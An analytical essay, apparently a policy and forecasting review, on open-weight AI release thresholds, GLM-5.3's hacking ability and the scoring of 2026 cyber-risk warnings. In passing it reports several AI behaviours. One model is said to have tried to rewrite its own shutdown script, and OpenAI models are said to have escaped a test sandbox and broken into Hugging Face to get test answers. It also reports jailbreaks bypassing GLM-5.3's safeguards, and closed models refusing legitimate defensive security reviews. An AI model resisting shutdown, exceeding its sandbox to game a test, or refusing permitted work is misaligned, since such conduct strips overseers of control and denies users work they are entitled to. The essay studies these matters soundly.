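The policy does not put a number on "sufficient". Suppose a red line were a model that enabled half of novices to complete some dangerous task, and a trial found that 35% could do so, give or take 10 percentage points. The margin would be between 5 and 25 points. One expert might consider that ample and another reckless, and both could be following the policy. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not committed to publishing its full analyses of the margin.

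Before releasing any model openly, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service. In a recent assessment requested by DeepSeek, Concordia AI found that one of the company's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters, compared with 12% with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for an open release.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members and reviews major changes to the policy. 刘 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the members come from management and from teams including safety, legal affairs and product, with outside experts joining when necessary. DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, which should reduce pressure on the evaluators, but the committee that makes the decision includes people with a commercial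 interest in releasing the model.

DeepSeek has promised that each new model's documentation will confirm that the company assessed the model under its policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results and explain the decision to release. Outsiders can easily check this, and DeepSeek will have broken its rule if the next set of weights appears without such a statement. Outsiders could also challenge a rating, for example by showing that a model DeepSeek had rated L1 in cybersecurity outscored every other open model on the usual tests.

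It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by 4 December, a day after publishing it, and gave no reason. DeepSeek may only be correcting the text, but a voluntary commitment is easy to withdraw, and people can hold DeepSeek to these rules only if it stands by them.

### How a relative threshold can rise

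All four developers compare new models with existing ones to some extent, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But each release raises the baseline against which developers compare the next model.

Suppose a test measures dangerous ability on a scale from 0 to 100, and experts agree that a model scoring above 60 would be too dangerous to release. The strongest open model scores 42. Four developers each have a rule that lets them release a model if it scores at most 5 points above the strongest open one.

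| Developer | Strongest open model so far | New model | Relative rule | Fixed limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 47 | Allows release | Allows release |
| B | 47 | 52 | Allows release | Allows release |
| C | 52 | 57 | Allows release | Allows release |
| D | 57 | 62 | Allows release | Forbids release |

The last model is above the level that everyone considered too dangerous, yet no developer has broken its rule. If D had tried to release first, its model would have been 20 points ahead of the strongest open model, and the same rule would have prevented the release.

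The process is faster if one developer has no rule. If that developer releases a model that scores 70, the other four may immediately release models that score up to 75. A relative threshold therefore lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the rest.

DeepSeek's levels can similarly shift without any change to the model. If DeepSeek finished a model in January that matched the best closed models in cybersecurity, the model would be L3, and DeepSeek would have to document a safety margin before releasing the weights. If the closed models had improved by June, the same model would be L2. If another company then released the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's would become L1, which requires no red-line analysis. DeepSeek could therefore get from the strictest level to the most lenient one by waiting, and given the usual lag between closed and open models, the wait might be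 less than a year.

The policy contains a partial remedy. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek has to record in each risk estimate both what a model adds on its own and what it contributes to the accumulated risk. In the example with four developers, D would have to note that open models had already gained 15 points since the start and that its own model would bring the total to 20. Unless DeepSeek publishes the estimate, only people inside the company would see the rise. The red lines could also stop the rise for L2 and L3 models, as long as DeepSeek doesn't move the lines.

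A fixed limit stops the rise only if most developers observe it. Once a competitor has released the weights of a model that scores 70, a developer that still refuses to release models scoring above 60 gives up users and research without making the public much safer. It will be under pressure to raise its limit, as OpenAI anticipated with the clause in its framework. Outsiders can at least see when a published limit changes, whereas a relative threshold can rise by the same amount with no change to the policy's text.

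## GLM-5.3 and the prediction of severe cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could on its own find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Several people warned of serious harm if attackers got such a model. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that did almost as well on one of Anthropic's tests. This is the most visible case of an open-weight model meeting the condition of a public warning. People still disagree about the outcome, partly because nobody had said how much harm would count as serious.

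### The April warnings

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner would not allow, such as hand over files. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. A report by the investment firm Activant Capital, *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026), compares it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic asked both models to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

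Mythos Preview was also good at finding new flaws. The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, cites Anthropic's disclosure that the model had found thousands of serious ones across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They then found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

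Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and often defends open models, later collected three warnings from that week in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Anthropic's announcement of 7 April said "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", potentially beyond people committed to using them safely, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". On 9 April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers who got hold of the model would have "zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth", and wrote, "It would be chaos." (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers have not yet had a chance to fix.) On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster".

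These warnings have different conditions. Anthropic's applies to any model with similar abilities, so another company's release could meet its condition. Mowshowitz and Wiblin were talking about Mythos Preview itself, at a time when defenders had barely begun to fix the flaws it could find. A similar model released months later, after extensive repairs, would be a different and milder test of their warning.

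There was also no public test for deciding when another model had caught up. Anthropic later said that when it announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough to measure the model. Researchers soon published two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The threshold in the April warnings was therefore an example, "a model like this one", and people had to work out afterwards which models counted.

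### Lambert's reply

Lambert answered the warnings the same month. According to a summary by the website 4o4-ai, he thought that people who used Mythos Preview to argue against open weights were wrong to treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed. He also thought they were wrong to assume that anyone who downloaded a model's weights could get the same results as its developer without the necessary computing power and supporting software. He saw the reaction as a repeat of earlier scares about open models.

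PulseAugur's *Author dismisses open-weight AI fears, citing historical patterns and cybersecurity nuances*, an automated summary of what appears to be the same post, adds that Lambert accepted the cyber risk was more tangible than the hypothetical dangers people had raised before. But he thought the delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability still provided a useful balance.

That argument depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do with it. Software companies could find and fix many old flaws in two years, but two months might not be enough for one difficult repair. Lambert's point about the changing gap is therefore awkward for his own side, since a shrinking gap leaves defenders less time.

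By June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that security researchers feared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which people could already download, would make advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to access. The model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks independently, and cost about half as much to run.

### How far open models trailed in July

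In July the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the lag. It matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models that had similar scores, and measured the time between their release dates. By this method the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, so each counted for 12.5 percentage points of the expert-level score, and the test could easily have missed a small difference in ability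 at that level.

The other kind of test required a model to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. On the 32-step corporate network later used to test Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model in cybersecurity even when it was released. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than seven months, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro.

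UK AISI considered the network tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Its cost figures weaken Lambert's argument about computing power. One long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and the cost of running a private copy would differ. But attackers can rent computing power, and these prices would deter few criminal groups.

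If open models continued to trail by 4 to 7 months, one would match Mythos Preview roughly between August and November 2026. UK AISI didn't make this forecast and warned against making it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023, and its results did not show whether open models would make similar jumps.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

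Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

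The company presented the release as helpful to defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for that rule.

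GLM-5.3 was far better at hacking than GLM-5.2, its predecessor from June. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for real flaws, while GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, although the two share a base model. UK AISI had measured the lag of GLM-5.2 only a month before, so an estimate of the lag can go out of date within weeks, even without a new base model.

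Accounts of how this happened differ. Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments, while KrASIA reported that the company called the abilities "emergent" and said they appeared as it expanded its training more generally. Both could be true if the cyber tasks were a small part of a larger programme. The difference matters because developers would find it much harder to leave dangerous skills out of an open model if general training in coding produces them anyway.

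### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Several organisations tested GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's on 29 September, and *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) gives its main figures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a third assessment, by the security company Irregular. Lambert reports on an experiment by the research group Epoch AI.

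| Tester | What the model had to do | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Find known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5%, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Z.ai | Write exploits for real flaws (ExploitBench) | 54.4%, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | The most capable open-weight model |
| Anthropic | Build working exploits | 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview |
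| Irregular | Carry out multi-stage attacks | Completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once |
| Epoch AI | Find flaws and combine them into an attack | A working attack on Firefox |

Only Anthropic's result in this table compares GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of them and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. The 1.5-percentage-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance could easily explain it. A difference this small would also matter little to an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit 73% of the time with GLM-5.3 and 77% of the time with Mythos Preview. In practice, some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, so repeated attempts at a hard one would help less.

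Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in presenting the release as reckless. But this result also makes Anthropic's own model look less exceptional, which is against its interest. Lambert, who disagreed with Anthropic about the danger, accepted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold "by all measures".

GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but the evidence that it had caught up at whole attacks is much weaker. Z.ai itself said the model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them deeply or carrying out complete operations. UK AISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 trailed by less on short tasks than on long attacks. Irregular's test was closer to a complete operation, since the model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 failed ten of the 13 scenarios on every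 attempt. Its three successes were still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and they resembled a pattern Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

In a separate test, Irregular used a common method, planting flaws in well-known open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice changes to it. This would be much less useful for finding a flaw that had been in the original all along, as most real ones are, so the method may exaggerate how well a model finds new flaws. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code in this way.

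Epoch AI's experiment avoided this problem because it was a search for real flaws. The resulting attack could have copied files from a Firefox user's computer when they visited a malicious website. Lambert pointed out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, and that finding an exploit is only one stage of a successful crime. This is a fair reason not to equate an exploit with harm, though criminals are already good at getting people to visit websites.

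The testers agreed that the model's refusals offered little protection. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A skilled user could have trained away even strong refusals.

### A prediction "set up to be wrong"

"The cyber risk discourse is broken", a post Lambert published on 6 October, argued that events were refuting the April warnings. The weights had been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw "little public evidence that much has changed". Blanco reports Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by then. Lambert wrote that critics of open weights had "effectively been making a falsifiable prediction" that current open models would cause substantial and unprecedented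 harm by crippling "our cyber infrastructure". He concluded, on the evidence he had, that the critics were "set up to be wrong".

Lambert was right to treat the release as a test, and few people in the debate had tried to check either side's predictions against results. But the prediction he described was his own version. None of the three warnings he later quoted contains the word "crippling" or says that the harm would be unprecedented. They also give no dates, so a month without severe attacks is only weak evidence against them. Critics told him that AI safety researchers had never said there would be a true disaster. Wiblin had used almost exactly those words, so the objection was wrong about at least one prominent person. Lambert's own answer, that what matters is how people hear a claim, whatever its exact words, was weaker. That may be a good rule for public communication, but using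 it for scoring holds forecasters responsible for forecasts they did not make.

He also claimed, more boldly, that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have clearly increased, but that this would have looked more like an acceleration than a sudden change in the level of risk.

The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence for this. By then, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found more than 10,000 flaws with it. An accidental release in April would have given attackers the model before defenders had done most of that work. If the warnings helped persuade companies to join Project Glasswing, they may also have prevented some of the harm they predicted.

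### Black October

Two weeks after Lambert's post, companies and open-source projects disclosed a series of serious flaws and break-ins within a few days. People online called the series "Black October". The best-known flaws were a pair in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Researchers named the pair PHP2Shell, and it allowed an attacker to run code on another person's server.

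Defenders found these flaws using closed models. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, a software developer's account of the week, Silcock (2026) says that two teams discovered them independently, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One team came from the security company Calif, working in an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and the other from Wiz, which belongs to Google. A security audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation had set it aside because nobody could work out how to exploit it. The models' main contribution in that case was to show that the flaw could be exploited in practice.

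News of the flaws leaked, and PHP's developers released the fix a day early, on 21 October. Silcock reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then. Many website operators, including European governments, shut down their sites as a precaution. Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) emphasises how few people were available to help, noting that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

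Another flaw, in the code-sharing platform GitLab, received the maximum severity score of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026), it had been present in 12 years of releases. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that somebody soon tried to use it against the Alpine Linux project, which then rebuilt its server. The project found that updating GitLab alone had left part of the problem in place. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, reported in September that attackers had begun using an earlier GitLab flaw the day after it was announced.

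The events of that week are easy to overstate. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an AI newsletter, cites Joshua Achiam's count that only four of about 16 major incidents had taken place that week. Defenders had discovered the rest earlier and were now announcing them. The summary also mentions researchers who thought it misleading to call the week a victory for attackers, since much of it was defensive auditing and there was no proof of large-scale exploitation. This is compatible with Silcock's report of some exploitation. Silcock, who says he is not a security expert, also cites people who considered PHP2Shell overblown.

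The number of newly catalogued software flaws had reportedly risen from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000. This supports the claim that AI would uncover an enormous number of flaws, but it does not show how many of them attackers used. Once defenders announce and fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update.

The PHP case also shows the limits of a short delay. OpenAI's models reportedly found the flaws in August, but a fix was not released until 21 October. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 for more than six weeks of that time, so delaying its release by two weeks would not have left enough time to fix the flaws first. It is unknown whether GLM-5.3 could have found the same flaws.

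### Lambert's second thoughts

On 30 October Lambert returned to the subject in "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?" He still largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and he conceded that he should have defined "fine". He now expected software companies to go through an expensive and difficult change in how they work, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had calmly described a new period of instability. He considered Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two, and wrote that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital services.

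This is a better position than the one he took on 6 October, partly because it distinguishes between two outcomes: technology companies having to work very hard to keep their users safe, and public infrastructure no longer working. He thought the first was happening and the second was not. But events in between, such as a government shutting its own websites for a day, could count as either.

### The Binance theft and the November outages

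While Lambert was writing, thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Investigators blamed TraderTraitor, a group linked to North Korea. According to Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, the FBI also blamed North Korean hackers, and security experts believe such hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive people. The experts were describing the hackers' general methods and did not identify a model used against Binance.

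According to Binance, the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools before they took the money (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Fake interviews work by fooling people, and criminals used them before Mythos Preview existed. Lambert thought cryptocurrency was a poor place to look for new harm from AI because the industry has always suffered large thefts. This theft is still notable for its size, and a forecaster who had predicted "a cyber theft of more than $5 billion by the end of 2026" would have been right, whatever role AI played.

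In November, a series of failures led many people to suspect a coordinated attack. Microsoft's email services stalled in at least 74 countries and territories, every flight in the United States stopped for a time, and customers of several banks could not withdraw money. The Washington Spectator reported on 18 November that there was no public evidence that coordinated cyberattacks had caused the failures. Microsoft ruled out an attack and said that heavier traffic and reduced server capacity had triggered a software defect it had introduced months earlier.

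Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, concluded that the failures came mostly from companies rushing to install security fixes that broke other systems. One of his sources, the former cybersecurity reporter Nicole Perlroth, said that people were finding three times as many flaws with AI as a year earlier. She also said that attackers had been using a flaw for an average of seven days by the time a company released a fix. Perlroth now runs a company that specialises in such flaws, so she has an interest in people taking them seriously.

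Thompson's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't obviously fit the Microsoft failure, since the defect was months old. He also mentions analysts who thought the number of outages was normal and journalists were paying more attention. Without a count of outages in an ordinary month, nobody can choose confidently between these explanations.

Some of the incidents that month were real attacks. Equinor, Europe's largest gas supplier, confirmed on 17 November that attackers had hit some of its computer systems, though production continued. Norway's security authority reported that successful cyber operations against Norwegian companies had tripled in six months. The FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using AI to attack organisations worldwide.

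### Attacks and the models behind them

Attackers do use AI. According to Le Fil IA, the security company CrowdStrike identified four operators running campaigns with AI agents, and one of them reached at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, for compromising the software company ConnectWise. The group used ARTEX, an openly available framework for testing security with AI agents, against more than 2,250 organisations that use Microsoft 365. In some cases it gained privileged access in less than three hours.

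This is not in itself evidence about open-weight models, because an agent framework, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can often work with either open or closed models. In August, researchers at the company Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government. They found that the attackers used open-source AI agents, but this does not establish that the model behind those agents was open. Dream published the finding in the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before the weights were public, so it cannot be evidence of what followed their release.

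These attributions identify groups and tools, but they neither show nor rule out that an open-weight model was responsible. The developer of a closed model can search its records for signs of an attack, but Z.ai has no such records for a private copy of GLM-5.3. Investigators are therefore more likely to trace an attack to a closed model. Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, but this is weaker evidence that no such attack had happened than it would be for a closed model.

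### Marking the claims

The table marks the claims as they stood in late November 2026.

| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: similar abilities will spread before long | Met |
| Anthropic: the fallout "could be severe" | Too vague |
| Wiblin: in the hands of criminals or hostile states, Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" | Void as worded; not met so far if applied to GLM-5.3 |
| Mowshowitz: it would give attackers exploits for almost all software | Void as worded; too vague if applied to GLM-5.3 |
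| Mowshowitz: "It would be chaos" | Void as worded; too vague if applied to GLM-5.3 |
| Lambert: GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures" | Not met, though true of writing exploits |
| Lambert: the people giving warnings are "set up to be wrong" | Too vague |
| Lambert: an open Mythos Preview in April would have been "more or less fine" | Void, and too vague |

Anthropic's forecast that the abilities would spread is the clearest success. It had no deadline, but less than five months is "not long" on any ordinary reading. That forecast was about capability, so its success does not show that Anthropic was right about the harm. The claim that the harm "could be severe" would be consistent even with a decade without severe cyberattacks.

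Wiblin's claim runs the greatest risk of being wrong, because he said "would" and "disaster". Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview's weights, and Lambert discusses a leak only as a hypothetical, so the claim is void as Wiblin worded it. Many people would think that unfair, since the worry was about what Mythos Preview could do, and GLM-5.3 can do much of it. If the claim covers GLM-5.3, the fairest mark is "not met so far". The largest outages had other explanations, and Binance's account of its theft begins with someone being deceived, not with an exploit that an AI model built. A later investigation could change that mark, and Wiblin set no deadline for his prediction.

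The thousands of newly discovered flaws show that Mowshowitz's claim about exploits was right about the general direction. But a flaw is not yet an exploit, and nobody can check "essentially all the software on Earth". "Chaos", like Lambert's "fine", depends on who is judging. A system administrator who worked through the night of 21 October might call that week chaos, while someone whose favourite website was down for an afternoon might call it fine.

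A stricter forecaster would also have had to decide whether damage from rushed repairs counts. If a company breaks its own network while fixing a flaw that an AI model found, no attacker caused the damage, but the spread of AI hacking contributed to it. Anthropic's word "fallout" could include such damage, but Wiblin's claim probably could not, because it was about criminals and hostile states. If the November outages did come mainly from hurried fixes, this choice would determine whether they support the warning or are irrelevant to it.

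Lambert and the people he criticised both expected a clear increase in incidents if attackers got a model like Mythos Preview. They disagreed about how large it would be, but nobody gave a number. Norway's threefold increase in successful attacks could be Lambert's "acceleration" or an early part of Wiblin's "disaster", because neither man said how large an increase would prove him wrong.

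## What the open-weights side predicts: stronger defence and less concentrated power

Opponents of limits on open weights also make conditional predictions. They say open models will strengthen defenders, that restriction would hand control of AI to a few companies or governments, and that restriction would fail because somebody else would release the weights anyway.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The letter's later version lists Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, but not Anthropic. US officials had been considering measures against Chinese open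 models. According to Just Security, these ranged from disclosure requirements to a national emergency declaration that would restrict commercial transactions.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they release them. But they oppose prohibition because they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

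The letter contains several predictions but no date, measure or threshold for any of them. The tests in this table are therefore only suggestions.

| Claim in the letter | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Open weights increase competition and lower costs | Prices fall no faster for tasks that open models do well than for tasks they do badly |
| Open models broaden defensive capability | Security teams with open models work no faster than teams with approved access to closed ones |
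| A few closed models create single points of failure | Organisations that rely on closed models suffer no more disruption than those that run open ones |
| "Premature restrictions" stifle competition or drive innovation overseas | A country restricts weights, and its AI companies stay as numerous and successful as before |

The word "premature" makes the last claim hard to refute. If a country restricted weights and its AI industry flourished, a signatory could reply that the restriction wasn't premature. The main safety claim is also hard to refute, because the signatories write only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

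They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is the familiar demand for evidence first, again without an amount.

The letter doesn't rule out mandatory testing. An essay in Tech Policy Press agrees with the signatories that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A company could both sign the letter and accept that argument.

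### Anthropic's answer

Amodei replied within days in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

Amodei also proposed that the US keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. He also called for mandatory safety tests before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

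Only the testing proposal deals directly with the release of weights. It needs one threshold for which models to test and another for which results should stop a release, but Amodei specifies neither. He says the tests should cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and he welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models. He does not say what should happen to an open model that fails.

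In August, Amodei came a little closer to stating a threshold in a post on X. He supported testing open models "when they get closer to the frontier", and cited California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million cut-off. These conditions are easier to check, but they depend on a model's rank and a company's size. An exempt small company could release a dangerous model, and a model could escape testing because its competitors had improved, as under DeepSeek's levels.

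In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that a capability threshold with exemptions for small developers was the right structure, and that AI labs should not set the threshold's level alone.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Anthropic's statement ambiguous. He observed that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" might exclude the best ones. By early September, well before that year was up, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. If Mythos Preview is the standard for "dangerous", GLM-5.3 is not one of the models that Amodei called a public good. In his July post, Amodei did not commit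 to that standard or any other.

### Do open models help defenders as much as attackers?

Amodei rejected what he took to be the letter's claim, that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against that virus would take years even in the best case.

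The signatories had made the weaker claim that open models "broaden defensive capability". They discussed attackers only in cybersecurity and did not mention biology. Amodei was answering a stronger claim, just as Lambert in October answered a stronger claim than the warnings about cyberattacks had made. But the stronger claim is what matters for policy, because the signatories' claim would be true even if a model helped defenders a little and attackers a great deal.

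An accident earlier in July gave supporters of open models their best-known example. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals to measure how well they could write exploits. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face shut the models out two days later and disclosed the incident on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its models as the intruders.

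According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to investigate the incident with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The staff then ran Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own computers. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and report that they finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data, and the credentials it contained, on the company's systems.

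This incident shows that closed models don't always meet defenders' needs, and that an open model can help when closed ones refuse. But it can't show how often this happens or how much difference it makes. Hugging Face's estimate of the time saved is plausible, but no second team analysed the same records without GLM-5.2 for comparison.

The comparison also has the same weakness as the 2023 MIT experiment on pandemic agents, because it compares a model that answers with models that refuse. A fairer test would use a closed model whose developer has lifted the refusals for a trusted defender, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the break-in. If Hugging Face had already had that access on 11 July, the main advantage of GLM-5.2 might have been privacy. That is still a real advantage, and an organisation under attack can't always wait for a developer to approve its request for access.

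The incident provides no evidence of how much open models help criminals, because the intruders were closed models run by their own developer. It does show that keeping weights private does not prevent every accident. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would work with attack code, and it would do the same for an attacker. CAISI's testers had found that it never refused to write exploits.

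Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company's business depends on open models, and it signed the letter a week later, but OpenAI's account supports the main facts. Brookings went further and used the case to argue that closed models' safeguards can themselves create security problems.

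In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng gives another example. When his team tried to check its own software for flaws, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both declined to complete the review, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng says several security officers have told him about the same problem. These cases suggest that such refusals are not isolated, although people are more likely to write about a refusal than about a review that a model completed. However, the teams that discovered the PHP2Shell flaws used closed models. Defenders clearly benefit from capable models, but the evidence that those models need open weights is weaker.

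To test whether open models help defenders "at least as much" as attackers, forecasters would need a common unit. One possibility is time. Suppose that after a flaw becomes public, defenders need 20 days to install a fix and attackers need 10 days to write an exploit. Attackers then have a window of

20 − 10 = 10 days

A new open model could change both numbers.

| Effect of the model | Days to fix | Days to exploit | Attackers' window |
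|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Both sides work twice as fast | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Attackers speed up much more | 15 | 1 | 14 |

When both sides work twice as fast, the window halves, because defenders save ten days and attackers save five. In the last row, attackers save nine days and defenders save five, so the window grows. By this measure, the prediction is right if open models save defenders at least as many days as they save attackers. The calculation leaves out the number of attackers, which an open model could also increase.

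Some relevant figures exist. In September, for example, attackers began using a GitLab flaw the day after its announcement. But nobody has separated the effect of open models from that of closed ones, so the prediction can't yet be scored. It would lose support if the window grew after strong open models came out but not when only closed models had improved.

### Would restriction concentrate power?

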